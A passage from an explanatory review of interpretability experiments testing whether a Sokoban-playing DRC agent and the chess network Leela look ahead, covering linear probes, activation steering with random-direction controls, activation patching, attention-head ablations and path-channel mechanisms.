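| 0.93 | 0.40 | The network computes a useful fixed guess, which could account for the score on the future |
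| 0.50 | 0.40 | Neither general encoding of the board nor this guess explains the score |

For the greedy agent in the open room, the matching rule is the direction of the next step toward the target. The probe would decode this direction with 100% accuracy, compared with 90% for the future move, so the researcher would have no reason to conclude that the agent looks ahead.

For a fair comparison, the control rule has to be about as hard to compute as the future. One way to check this is to train small networks with one, two or four layers from scratch on each label, using the same data, and adjust the rule until the scores are similar at each depth. The nearest-target map will often agree with the real future, so the researcher should also report how often they match. If they match on most of the squares that matter, a probe for one is nearly a probe for the other, and equal scores are weak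 evidence of which one the network computes.

If the future takes many steps to compute, no shallow rule will be as hard to compute, so the researcher will be comparing a hard label with an easier one. A high score on the easier label is then expected and does not count against look-ahead. A low score on both rules does not prove look-ahead either, because the network could still be predicting the future from a large store of patterns.

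## Intervening to see whether the network uses the decoded future

To test whether the network uses the decoded future, researchers change the activations partway through a computation and check whether the output changes to match. Baselines and control tasks can't test this, because they only show whether the future is present in the activations or comes from the probe.

### Why decodable information can go unused

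Suppose a layer holds two activations, *a* and *b*, that are equal on every normal input, and later layers use only *a*. A probe that reads *b* will predict the future as well as one that reads *a*, but changing *b* won't affect the output. Training changes a network's weights only to improve its behaviour, so it is unlikely to remove *b*.

In Sokoban, the agent always pushes a box from behind, so the routes of the boxes determine much of where the agent will have to stand. A network that decides on the box routes could therefore contain decodable information about the agent's path without using that information to choose a move.

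The example also shows why a failed intervention is hard to interpret. If an experimenter changes *b* and nothing happens, the network may still depend on the same information in *a*. This concern applies to the Sokoban probes, because later work on path channels found that they put some weight on units that merely correlate with the plan.

### Adding a probe's direction to the activations

Bush and colleagues used the weights of their linear probes to steer the agent. For each square of the board, the probe gives answer *k* the score *w*ₖ · *g*, where *g* is the vector of 32 activations on that square. To push the network toward answer *k*, they added the probe's weights to the activations:

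*g*′ = *g* + *w*ₖ

The score for *k* becomes *w*ₖ · *g* + ‖*w*ₖ‖², so it rises by the squared length of the weight vector, whatever it was before. The score of each of the other four answers changes by the dot product of its weight vector with *w*ₖ.

They tested this in two sets of 200 levels, each made from 25 handcrafted levels in eight orientations. Every level has a short route and a long one, and without intervention the agent takes the short one. They tried to make it take the long one. In the "Agent-Shortcut" levels, the agent has to walk to the area with all the boxes and targets. In the "Box-Shortcut" levels, three boxes start next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to its target by either route.

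The steering had two parts:

1. At every step, they added the "never" direction to each square on the short route.
2. They added one arrow pointing into the long route. For the agent's path, it went on the first square of that route, and for a box, on the square where the box started. They removed it once the agent had stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it.

An attempt counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route, so steering that merely confused the agent would usually count as a failure.

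### The random-direction control

A big enough change to the activations could send the agent down the long route by accident, so Bush and colleagues repeated the experiment with the weights of randomly initialised probes, scaled to about the same length as the trained weights. They used five trained and five random probes for each condition. The table gives the average success rate and standard deviation across each set of five.

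| Steering | Layer | Trained directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route | 1 | 94.6% (±0.5) | 33.7% (±32.7) |
| Agent's route | 2 | 90.1% (±1.9) | 29.8% (±36.8) |
| Agent's route | 3 | 98.8% (±0.0) | 27.8% (±37.9) |
| Box's route | 1 | 56.2% (±1.4) | 31.5% (±13.9) |
| Box's route | 2 | 72.7% (±1.1) | 30.9% (±25.8) |
| Box's route | 3 | 80.6% (±2.4) | 4.1% (±5.4) |

The trained directions do better in every row, but results for the random ones vary widely. For the agent's route at layer 3, the random probes have a mean success rate of 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9 points. Since a success rate cannot fall below zero, a spread that large is possible only if at least one of the five random probes steered the agent onto the long route in roughly 70% of the levels or more.

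A likely reason is that the control also disturbs every square of the short route at every step. If this causes the rest of the network to treat the short route as unusable, the agent may take the only other route, whatever the direction of the disturbance. This explanation fits another of their experiments, in which they left out the "never" part and kept only the arrow. Steering became less successful, and the drop was much larger for the agent's route than for the box's. They infer that the agent chooses its own path largely by avoiding certain squares.

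The box results at layer 3 are the most convincing because random directions almost never worked there. At layer 1, trained directions beat random ones by 25 points, which is less than twice the standard deviation of the random results. Five random probes are too few to estimate how often an arbitrary direction would do as well as a trained one, and a few hundred would be much better.

Bush and colleagues multiplied the added vector by a factor α and found that steering succeeded less often when α was too low or too high. When α is too low, the vector does not change what the network represents, and when it is too high, it produces activations unlike any that occurred in training. Adding arrows to more squares along the long route helped when α was low and hurt when it was high.

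### Steering a later step to change the present one

In these levels, most of the steering concerns the agent's next choice, so a network that represents only its next move or two could produce the same results. A third set of 200 levels tests something closer to look-ahead. A box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target blocks the corridor and loses the level. The agent makes this mistake in all 200 levels unless it gets thinking steps first.

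Bush and colleagues added an arrow on the target at the corridor's mouth, meaning that the agent would later step into the corridor there. The arrow did not specify where to push the box, but steering at layer 2 often led the agent to push the box out of the way and solve the level. Representing a later step therefore changed an earlier push, as the definition of look-ahead requires of a plan.

When they instead steered the box's direction at layer 2, the trained probes did no better than random ones, even though box directions are easiest to decode at that layer. At layer 3, steering the box worked much better than steering the agent. The layer with the best probe score was therefore not the best place to steer the box. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between the agent's path and the box routes at layer 2 or between layers 2 and 3, and updates the box routes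 at layer 3.

### The smallest edit that changes the probe's answer

Taufeeque and colleagues used a more careful edit. Their question was how little they could change the activations *h* and still raise the probe's score to a chosen value α. If *p* is the probe's weight vector for the desired answer, the solution is

*h*′ = *h* + (*p* / ‖*p*‖²) · max(0, α − *h* · *p*)

If the score is already above α, the second factor is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise the edit moves *h* along *p* just far enough to reach α. For example, *p* = (3, 4) and *h* = (2, 1) give a score of 10. With α = 30, the score has to rise by 20. Since ‖*p*‖² is 25, the edit adds 20/25 of *p*, or (2.4, 3.2), and the new activations (4.4, 4.2) score 30. Adding the whole of *p*, as Bush and colleagues did, would give 35 here and add the same 25 points even to a score that was already high. Taufeeque and colleagues also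 set the scores of the competing directions to zero.

They applied the edit at about 24,000 points in play on hard levels and counted how often the agent's behaviour changed in the way the probe predicted. They report that simply adding the weights was not enough to steer the agent on these levels, and that their method was needed. They chose α for each probe by trying a range of values.

| Probe | What it predicts | F1 | Average effect | Best-case effect |
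|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | The way a box will next leave a square | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent direction | The way the agent will next leave a square | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | Which box the agent will move next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | Which target the agent will fill next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The next-box probe has a slightly higher F1 score than the agent-direction probe but slightly less effect. Both have a small fraction of the box-direction probe's effect, although their F1 scores are only 12 to 14 points lower. The network mainly follows one of the three or four parts of a plan that it would seem to represent judging by F1 alone.

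This comparison is also a control. The agent-direction and next-box probes carry information about the future, but editing the network along their directions seldom changed the behaviour they predict. Editing a DRC network along a successful probe's direction is therefore not enough to steer it.

The box-direction edit failed about half the time. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the network tended not to make pushes that would obviously lose the level, such as pushing a box against a wall it would later have to leave. They therefore added the best-case measure, in which they try all three alternative directions for a box and count a success if any of them works without causing such a deadlock.

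The higher best-case figures may mostly come from having three tries. If each try succeeded independently at the average rate, at least one would succeed in 1 − (1 − 0.493)³ = 87% of cases for box directions and 20% for agent directions, close to the reported 82.5% and 20.7%. The reported figures are consistent with the idea that the network resists losing moves, but they would look much the same if the edit failed at random.

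Bush and colleagues successfully steered the agent's own path in more than 90% of levels, but Taufeeque and colleagues did so in only 7.1% of cases. Differences between the levels probably explain much of this gap. In an Agent-Shortcut level, the agent only has to choose between two ways of walking to the boxes, and no box push depends on the choice. In an ordinary hard level, the box routes determine most of the agent's steps. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same pattern in their own small levels. When the agent had two equally good paths, editing its direction on the first step determined which one it took, but when there were more options, editing the box directions worked better. They conclude that the network follows box directions first and uses agent directions as secondary guidance.

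Bush and colleagues also steered more heavily, blocking the whole short route at every step, while Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the square that the box or agent was on. The rest of the board still encoded the old plan, which they suggest may explain some of the failures. In an almost empty level, they steered a box for four steps. The agent followed the steering, then switched to a shorter route of its own once the steering stopped, so the network had not adopted the imposed route as a lasting plan.

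### Activation patching in chess

Steering tests one direction that the experimenter has chosen in advance. Activation patching replaces all the activations at one place with those from a run on a different input, so it tests whether the place matters without assuming how the network encodes anything there. Jenner and colleagues applied it to Leela:

1. Run Leela on a puzzle position and on a slightly altered version of it.
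2. Run Leela on the original position again, but at one layer replace the 768 activations on one square with those from the altered position.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual and measure how much the probability of the correct move falls.

They measure the fall in log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the correct move. A fall of 1 lowers a probability of 50% to about 27%.

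The result depends heavily on the altered position. If an opponent's pawn suddenly attacks the square where the first move lands, any network will change its mind, and patching will mostly find the places that detect simple threats. Jenner and colleagues wanted alterations that matter only to a network that sees further. They generated a few hundred candidates for each puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving some other piece to an empty square. They then filtered them:

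- Leela has to give the original best move less than 10% in the altered position.
- The weak network's log odds for that move may fall by no more than 0.2.
- The altered position must not be much better for the player, according to Leela's own estimate of the winning chances. Otherwise Leela might drop the old move only because a much stronger one had appeared, such as capturing a queen.

From the remaining candidates, they chose the one that least changed the move probabilities of the weak network, which they also used to select the puzzles.

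In the early layers, patching has the largest effect on the altered square, the only square where the inputs differ. In the last layers, it has the largest effect on the square where the first move lands, because Leela computes the move's final score from that square and the starting square. In between, the square where the third move lands becomes important. At layer 10, patching it reduces the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, which would lower a move's probability from 50% to 13%.

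For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the square with the largest effect in each puzzle, leaving out the altered square and the two landing squares. At layer 10 its average effect was 0.55, which would lower a probability of 50% to 37%. This is a demanding baseline because it uses the most damaging of 61 squares in each puzzle. It rules out the possibility that Leela is so fragile that disturbing any square would do equal damage.

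The opponent's reply showed no such effect. Jenner and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles, or that suppressing the opponent's best reply does not make the first move look worse. The third move's starting square also mattered less than its destination square.

Patching shows that the landing square's activations contain information that Leela's move depends on, and the probe shows that the third move can be read from the activations, including those on that square. Neither result shows that this is the same information. Patching replaces 768 numbers at once, and some of them may describe the present position, such as which pieces attack the square or how exposed the king is from there. The closest test to the Sokoban steering would change only the part of the activations that the probe reads, so that the probe predicted a different third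 move, and then check whether Leela's first move changed. Jenner and colleagues report no such experiment.

### One link in head L12H12

If Leela uses the third move to choose the first, information has to travel from the third move's landing square to the first's. Jenner and colleagues looked for the route by patching the output of each of Leela's 360 attention heads (24 in each of 15 layers), one at a time. Patching the twelfth head in layer 12, which they call L12H12, had a much larger average effect than patching any other. They modelled their probe on this head.

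An attention head computes 4,096 weights, one for each pair of squares, that determine how much information passes from one square to the other. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest weight in head L12H12 is the one that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Jenner and colleagues set only this weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5. A drop of 1.5 would lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect overall.

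Leela computes about 1.5 million attention weights for each position, so it is remarkable that one can matter this much. But the effect was smaller than 1.5 in most puzzles, where Leela either has other ways of passing the information along or relies on it less.

Jenner and colleagues also tested how Leela works out the consequences of the third move. They found 78 attention heads that each follow the moves of one type of piece: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. They reasoned that if the third move is a rook move, Leela might use the rook heads to find out what a rook on the landing square would attack. They cut the links that carry information out of that square in the heads for the type of piece making the third move, but kept the link to the square the piece comes from. Leela could then still represent the move but would have trouble computing its consequences. The log odds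 fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Cutting the heads for other types of piece, or cutting links from a random square, had little effect.

This is better evidence of look-ahead than the landing-square result because it interferes with the step that finds what a piece could do from a square it has not reached yet. The same heads probably have simpler uses too, as Jenner and colleagues acknowledge. A stored pattern such as "a rook that can reach h4 and attack the king from there" would also need information to travel along the lines rooks move on.

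### Causal look-ahead that does not decide the move

A representation can causally affect a network's output without controlling it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, an intermediate layer of Leela finds the solutions to 8,648 puzzles, but the final output drops them. To ensure that Leela could clearly follow the winning line, the researchers kept only puzzles in which it gives each of the solver's later moves more than 50% probability once the earlier correct moves are on the board.

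They then repeated the patching and the cut in L12H12. Leela doesn't play the correct move in these puzzles but still gives it some probability, so the tests measure how much of that probability disappears. Patching the third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect in the middle layers. Cutting the single link in L12H12 reduced the correct move's log odds by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of the puzzles, and had a larger effect than cutting the other 4,095 links together in 61.6% of the puzzles. In the paper's most detailed example, a forced mate in two, cutting the link lowered the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

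By these measures, the look-ahead works much as it does in the puzzles that Leela solves. After the last attention step, the right move still ranks first in 63.4% of the puzzles Leela fails, so the final feed-forward layer, which processes each square separately, is mostly responsible for dropping it.

The researchers suspected a preference for safe play. To measure it, they took human-designed evaluation terms from an older version of the chess engine Stockfish, such as the safety of the player's own king and the opponent's threats. For each term, they calculated the average change that Leela's move probabilities would produce. They then used positions from general play, not puzzles, to find the direction in the activations that most increases this average change, and pushed the activations the opposite way.

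The best result came from reducing the weight Leela gives to the opponent's threats at layer 13. On a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, this steering raised the share Leela solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. At a fixed strength, Leela solved 519 puzzles it had previously missed and failed 129 it had previously solved. The same steering recovered 71.7% of the dropped solutions. Steering along 50 random directions, with the strength tuned the same way, had much less effect.

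The experiment supports the claim that a preference for safety overrides solutions Leela has already found, but the steering also helped on puzzles where no layer had found a solution. It solved 34.4% of such puzzles in the ordinary set, and the published rates imply that these make up nearly half of the 519 gains. Puzzles tend to reward sacrifices and forcing moves, so any push toward aggressive play should solve more of them, whether or not look-ahead had already found the solution.

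These puzzles show why behaviour alone is an inadequate measure of success when testing for look-ahead. The Sokoban experiments count an intervention as successful only if the agent acts differently. But a computed future could influence a network's choice even if the network makes the same move after the intervention in every level, because a stronger preference outweighs that influence. Measuring the change in each move's probability, as the chess experiments do, would detect it.

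### A stored guess can also drive behaviour

Suppose a Sokoban network contains a large table that gives a route for each arrangement of box, target and walls, and a second route in case the first is unavailable. The network looks up the current arrangement, writes the route onto the board's squares as arrows, and follows the arrows without ever working out where a push leads.

This network would pass the steering tests. A probe would read the arrows, and marking the short route as "never" would make the network write out its second route, which the agent would then follow. Steering with random directions would mostly fail. The table must be fairly rich, because Bush and colleagues' steering supplies only the first arrow of the long route and the agent completes the rest. A rule that always moves a box along its row and then its column could not complete a route around walls. In handcrafted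 levels with only two sensible routes, however, a modest table might be enough.

The chess patching results allow the same explanation. If Leela recognised the knight sacrifice on g6 as a stock pattern, it could store a prediction of the rook move at the h4 square. L12H12 could then carry that prediction to g6, where it would raise the probability of the sacrifice. Altering the position to break the pattern would remove the prediction, so patching h4 from that position would lower the probability. The weak network would barely react to the alteration if it had never learned the pattern.

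Steering and patching show that the network uses the decoded future. But both methods overwrite this information after the network has computed it, so they do not test how the network derives it from the board.

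## Tests that a fixed rule should fail and look-ahead should pass

To find out how a network derives its decoded plan, researchers look for positions where the obvious move is wrong because of something far away. They check whether the plan starts out wrong and then becomes correct, and whether this takes longer when the cause is farther away.

Suppose the reason lies *d* squares from the agent, and the researcher can change *d* while leaving everything near the agent as it was. Different networks should then behave differently:

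- A network that applies a rule to nearby squares makes the same wrong move at every distance, and extra computation doesn't help.
- A network that recognises the whole layout as a stored pattern makes the right move at every distance, after about the same amount of computation.
- A network that works through the squares in between begins with the obvious move and corrects it, and the correction comes later when *d* is larger.

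The DRC agent suits this test because experimenters can give it thinking steps at the start of a level, during which it stays still. These steps give it more computation but no new information, since the board doesn't change.

### The corridor levels

Bush and colleagues built levels with the same trap as one of their steering experiments. Pushing a box onto a nearby target earns a reward but blocks a corridor that the agent still has to enter. The target lies in the corridor's only entrance, with the box next to it and the agent next to the box. A second box and target lie at the far end of the corridor.

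Bush and colleagues made copies of each layout with corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares, bending the two longer ones to fit the eight-by-eight room. The agent faces the same choice in every copy, and only the distance to the far box changes. They then gave the agent between zero and five thinking steps and counted the levels it solved.

| Corridor length | Thinking steps needed to solve at least half the levels | Ticks of computation before the first move |
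|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 10 | 2 | 9 |
| 14 | 3 | 12 |

(The paper's text once gives the second length as 4, evidently by mistake.) The last column follows from the agent's design: it runs three ticks for every thinking step and three more before its first move.

A rule that looked only at nearby squares would fail at every corridor length, and a stored pattern for the whole layout would not need more time for longer corridors. The results fit a computation that moves along the corridor at a steady rate. Because the experiment counts only whole thinking steps, the rate could be anywhere from about three to just under six squares per step. The agent's nine layers can pass information from neighbour to neighbour across at most nine squares per step, so a computation that advances square by square could reach this rate.

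Bush and colleagues report 80 levels for each length, but these were made by reflecting and rotating eight handcrafted layouts, so they are weaker evidence than 80 independent levels would be. Eight layouts in eight orientations would give 64 levels, so one of the figures is probably wrong. Either way, "half the levels" may amount to four or five distinct layouts.

The right choice is also the same in every level. An agent that simply became less eager to fill a target the longer it waited would solve more of these levels with more thinking. This rule wouldn't explain why longer corridors need more thinking, but testing the agent on copies with an empty corridor, where filling the near target is correct, could rule it out directly. Another control would add the same winding corridor in a part of the room that the agent never needs to enter. If thinking time still grew with the corridor's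 length, the agent would be spending that time encoding a complicated board. Bush and colleagues describe neither control.

### How the decoded plan reverses

For corridors of 14 squares, Bush and colleagues report that the agent fails every level without thinking steps and solves every level with five. The statement accompanies drawings of five levels and may refer only to those. In each drawing, a probe decodes where the agent expects to step, once at the end of every thinking step. The map of arrows changes in the same order each time:

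1. After the third tick, when the agent would normally make its first move, the arrows lead it straight into the near box. This would push the box onto the near target and lose the level.
2. Over the next thinking steps, a chain of arrows grows backward from the far box along the corridor.
3. The chain reaches the target in the entrance. The map now has the agent stepping onto that square to enter the corridor, which it can't do if a box is parked there.
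4. The first arrows change, and the agent pushes the near box aside.

The order matters because the agent changes its current move only after the chain arrives. Earlier steering results support this reading. Adding a single arrow at the entrance by hand often made the agent push the box away without any thinking time.

Five selected drawings can't establish that the order holds in general. A stricter analysis would record, for every level, the tick when the chain reaches the entrance and the tick when the first arrows change. If the agent works through the corridor, the first arrows should change soon after the chain reaches the entrance, however long the corridor is.

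The 200 levels in that steering experiment, which Bush and colleagues call "Cutoff" levels, come from 25 layouts with corridors of various lengths. With enough thinking steps, the agent solves the vast majority of them. Without thinking, it fails all 200, which is surprising because it solved at least half of the shortest corridor levels that way. Bush and colleagues may have picked layouts that the agent fails without thinking. That would make sense for testing whether steering can replace thinking, but the result would then be weak evidence of how often the agent is short-sighted.

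### Plans that improve on an unchanged board

A similar improvement occurs on ordinary levels. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps in 1,000 episodes and applied their one-square probes after each of the 15 ticks. Macro F1 rose over the ticks at all three layers, both for the agent's path and for the boxes' routes. The board did not change during this time, so a probe on the raw board would have given the same predictions at every tick. The improvement must therefore come from computation inside the network.

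This improvement is weaker evidence of planning than it looks. The agent starts each episode with a blank memory, and even a simple rule would need a few ticks to fill it. The labels also record what the agent did after the last tick, when it acted on its latest memory, so later guesses would predict its behaviour best even if the plan changed without getting better. The share of levels solved is a better measure of plan quality because it doesn't depend on agreement between the plan and the behaviour.

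By that measure, the extra computation helps. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that six thinking steps raised their agent's success rate on medium levels by 4.7%, although the rate fell slightly beyond 16 steps. Levels that the agent solved only after more thinking had longer optimal solutions. In levels that it solved with six thinking steps but not without them, the agent without thinking steps put its first box on a target about four steps too early. The corridor levels were built to provoke this mistake, but here it occurs in levels not designed for that purpose.

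The trained agent also gains extra time to plan by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium levels, and most began in the first five steps of an episode. On hard levels, they compared each step in a cycle with a step at the same point in another episode where the agent was not circling. The decoded plan had an F1 of 51.1% at the start of a cycle, compared with 68.1% for the matched steps. Its F1 then rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles, compared with 0.60 points elsewhere.

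The faster gain alone would prove little, because a poor plan has more room to improve. Two substitution experiments are more convincing. Forcing the agent to think for six steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the cycles it would otherwise have made in its first five steps. Taufeeque and colleagues also held the agent still just before a cycle, for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then took the same path as it had after the original cycle for 30 steps or more. The agent evidently needed the time rather than the movement, whereas a network that looked up its answer in a single step would gain nothing from waiting.

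### Walls that appear and disappear

Bush and colleagues also changed the board mid-episode. In five levels, they added a wall across a box's planned route after the first step. In all five, the decoded route changed over the next steps to go around the wall. In five other levels, they removed a wall to open a shorter route. The decoded plan switched to the shorter route in three of these levels but not in the other two. In one of the failures, a box could have gone left and then up to its target, but the decoded route still went right, up, left and down.

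These are illustrations, so the counts of five out of five and three out of five are not success rates. The successes don't rule out a fixed rule either, because a rule that worked out a new route from the current board at every step would also adapt to a new wall.

The failures are more informative. A network that planned afresh at each step, by whatever method, would find the shorter route as soon as it opened. The agent instead seems to keep a finished route in memory until something on the board, such as a new wall, invalidates it. Removing a wall leaves the old route valid. Bush and colleagues similarly suggest that the agent treats some routes as complete and stops looking for others.

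Bush and colleagues also tried unfamiliar boards. The agent had trained only on levels with four boxes, but the decoded arrows still connected boxes to targets when there were five or six. They did so even on boards without an agent, although on some of these the plan faded after many steps, which the researchers can't explain. Memorized whole-board patterns would help little on such boards, but a rule that handled each box separately would work, so these examples don't show that the agent weighs one plan against another.

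### Whether the DRC agent searches

Bush and colleagues concluded that the agent performs a parallel, bidirectional search. The decoded routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and several grow during the same tick. A convolutional layer updates every square at once, whereas a conventional search program examines one position at a time.

They also see evidence that the agent evaluates its plans. In one level, the map at first shows two boxes going to the leftmost target, but one of them can reach only that target. By the fifth tick, the map shows the other box going to a different target.

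Taufeeque and colleagues concluded in 2024, with low confidence, that the agent does not search explicitly. They trained probes to read the value of each plan and found no representation of it. The number of thinking steps a level needed also did not correlate with the number of positions that A*, a conventional search algorithm, examined before solving it. In one level, the decoded route of a box changed partway through, so the agent had considered more than one plan over time, but they found no sign that it held several plans at once or compared them.

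Neither negative result is strong. The probe's failure means only that this probe could not extract a value. The comparison with A* assumes that the network would take longer when a conventional program has more positions to examine, but the thinking time of a network that extends all its routes at once should depend on how long the routes are. Taufeeque and colleagues found that levels needing more thinking have longer solutions, so their two results together are roughly what we would expect from a parallel method. They also allow that the network might search with a different heuristic from the one they gave A*.

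### How path channels extend and prune a route

In 2025, an overlapping group examined the same network's weights directly in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The DRC agent has 96 channels, 32 in each of its three layers, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 and labelled 59 as path channels. For example, a high number on a square in a "box-right" channel means that a box on that square will later move right.

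To check the labels, researchers erased what a group of channels had stored from the previous step and had the network recompute those channels from its latest input. This reduced the number of levels solved by 57.6% for the path channels, 10.5% for the other 37 channels, and 41.3% for a random 37 of the path channels. If the network could compute its whole route from the board in a single step, erasing the stored copy would have done little harm. The drop suggests that the network builds the route over several steps.

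The network builds a route in the following way:

1. Weights that respond to boxes, targets and the agent write a first arrow next to each of them.
2. Other weights, which Taufeeque and colleagues call plan extension kernels, copy each arrow to the next square in its direction. One set extends routes forward from boxes, and another extends them backward from targets. Each layer of computation moves a route by one square.
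3. Weaker kernels add turns, so a route bends only when it can't continue straight.
4. Walls and other obstacles write negative numbers into the path channels, which stops routes from running into them.
5. The same extension kernels carry the negative numbers back along a blocked route and erase it.
6. Where routes in different directions compete for the same square, each weakens the others and the strongest survives. Separate long-term channels, which are exempt from this competition, store moves that are due on the same square later.

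One of their test levels closely resembles the fork with a distant dead end. A route grows backward from the target and reaches a square where it could go straight or turn. It goes straight because the kernels for continuing straight are stronger, then meets a wall, turns, and meets another wall. Negative numbers spread back from the second wall to the fork and weaken the straight branch. The other branch then grows from the fork and joins the route coming from the box.

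Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the run but forced the numbers at the second wall to be positive. The network didn't turn back, and its final plan ran through the wall. Its choice at the fork therefore depended on what it had found at the wall several squares ahead, which a stored template for the correct branch would not have needed.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the same idea on a larger scale, in 512 levels. They chose moments when part of a route lost more than half its strength in one step, just after the number at a neighbouring square had turned negative. Making that number positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but in only 48.9% for short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative numbers in the short-term channels, such as the competition between routes.

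The mechanism also explains why the agent fails on large boards. Taufeeque and colleagues had earlier replaced the network's final stage, which accepts only boards of the training size, with a small probe that chose the same action 77.9% of the time. The adapted network solved zig-zag levels only up to 15 by 15 squares, however long it was allowed to compute. The values that represent a route shrink as the route gets longer and eventually vanish. Multiplying the weights that update the network's memory by 1.2 let it solve zig-zag levels of up to 25 by 25. Stronger weights can help a network that extends routes square by square, but they would have no obvious benefit for one that looked up stored routes.

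Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the 96 channels. They also can't explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another, or why a slight change in an obstacle's shape sometimes alters which plan it picks. They did find the same kinds of channels and kernels in four more copies of the network that they trained separately.

### Spreading rules or compared alternatives

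Local rules that spread arrows one square at a time would also take longer in longer corridors, and they do not have to compare two outcomes. In the corridor levels, a route would grow from the far box to the entrance, where it would conflict with the arrow that sends the near box onto the same square. The stronger would override the other. This explanation combines findings from two separately trained agents, so it remains an inference.

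Such spreading is still look-ahead, because the present move depends on how the later steps turn out. It is the same procedure as marking reachable squares round by round in the fork example. The arrows that Bush and colleagues decoded along the corridor form the path that the agent then walks, so the network appears to be spreading the path itself and not just a signal that triggers a fixed rule against blocking the corridor. The delay alone could not show this, because such a signal would take just as long to arrive.

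The corridor results therefore distinguish look-ahead from a static guess, but not spreading from search. Telling spreading from search requires situations in which the first route completed is not the best one.

| Situation | If the first complete route wins | If the network compares routes by their cost | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The corridor gets longer | Needs more time | Needs more time | Needs more time |
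| The longer of two routes is about to connect | Keeps the longer route | Switches to the shorter route | Kept the longer route (one level) |
| A shorter route opens after the plan is complete | Keeps the old route | Switches to the shorter route | Switched in three of five levels |

The second row comes from a test in which Taufeeque and colleagues wrote two unfinished routes for one box into the network's memory before it started. The routes were 13 and 7 squares long, and each stopped two squares short of the target. The network completed both and kept the longer one, because it reached the target with higher activation. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, the network kept the shorter one. In ordinary play, shorter routes usually connect first, so the agent appears to prefer them.

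The agent therefore does something between following one route and comparing complete plans. It extends several partial routes, abandons those that hit obstacles, and keeps the strongest. Whether this meets Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 definition of search depends on whether a route's strength counts as its value. Their 2025 paper compares the activations in path channels to a value function, a learned estimate of how much reward an action will bring. It also notes that these activations don't reflect a route's length, although each step reduces the agent's reward.

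A harder test would use two complete, legal routes, where the first to connect uses up something that another box needs later. The example in which two boxes are sent to one target comes close, but both routes end on the same square, so local competition could decide between them. If the routes never met, only a network that worked out the consequences of each plan would choose correctly.

### Chess lines of five and seven moves

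Leela computes its move in a single pass, so researchers can't give it thinking time. Cruz instead extended the tests of Jenner and colleagues from the third move to the fifth and seventh, which are the solver's third and fourth moves. The fifth-move tests use the same filtered puzzles as the earlier tests, and the seventh-move tests use about 2,200 longer ones.

Cruz labels each puzzle by the squares its moves land on, with a new digit for each new square. In a 112 puzzle, for example, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, and the third move lands on a different square.

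Probe accuracy falls with each further move. In puzzles labelled 1123456, where every move after the second lands on a new square, the probe finds the seventh move's square with low accuracy, though higher than the same probe achieves on a random network. Cruz infers that the seventh move is close to the limit of Leela's look-ahead. But a static guess from the current position could also beat the random network, and its accuracy would fall in the same way, because later moves depend on more replies and are harder to guess.

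Activation patching gives more specific results. In most kinds of five-move puzzle, replacing the activations on the fifth move's landing square changes the probability of the correct first move. The size of the effect depends on how the last three moves relate to each other:

| Puzzle label | Relation between the third, fourth and fifth moves | Effect of patching the fifth move's square |
|---|---|---|
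| 11223 | The reply lands where the third move landed, and the fifth move lands elsewhere | Strong |
| 11234 | All three land on different squares | Moderate |
| 11233 | The fifth move lands where the reply landed | Weak |

The seventh move follows a similar pattern. L12H12, the attention head that links the third move's square to the first, also matters for the fifth and seventh moves. Cruz therefore suggests that Leela handles the third, fifth and seventh moves in similar ways.

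If Leela recognised each tactical line as a separate pattern, we would have less reason to expect the same regularity at different depths. The result is some evidence for a general procedure, but captures follow each other in similar ways throughout a game, so a network could learn one set of capture patterns and apply it at each stage. If Leela worked through the moves in order, the fifth move should also become readable at a later layer than the third. Probe accuracy does rise from layer to layer, but gradual pattern recognition would also produce a general rise.

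The evidence that Leela looks ahead is limited because the results vary with the type of position. The fifth move's square hardly matters in 11233 puzzles, and L12H12 mattered less in some three-move puzzles than in others. The DRC agent applies the same extension kernels to every square of every level. Researchers have not found a mechanism this uniform in Leela, which may look ahead in some kinds of position and rely on recognition in others.

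Cruz also tested whether Leela computes more than one line of play, using 609 puzzles and altered positions designed to spoil one line at a time. When an alteration affected squares that one line depends on, Leela often switched to the other line. A network that had computed both lines would do this, but so would one that recognised two separate patterns, because spoiling one pattern would leave the move suggested by the other as the most probable.

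The corridor levels suggest a way to tell look-ahead from stored patterns. A researcher could change one distant piece so that one of two lines fails only at its fifth or seventh move, while the first moves of both lines still look equally attractive. If Leela then switched to the other line and a weak network kept its original preference, stored patterns for the first moves could not explain the switch.

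## Language models: separating preparation for later tokens from by-products

Like a game agent, a language model shapes its own future, because each token it writes becomes part of its input for the next. Planning probes are hard to interpret because neighbouring tokens share features. If a sentence is in French or a paragraph is about cooking, the model needs that fact to predict the next token, and the same fact narrows down the token ten places later. A probe can therefore predict later tokens from activations that the model computed only to predict the next one.

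The model may also prepare for later tokens by doing part of their computation in advance. It can do this because a transformer keeps its activations for every earlier token, and later positions can use them through attention. The DRC agent does something similar when it leaves a half-finished route in its memory for the next move.

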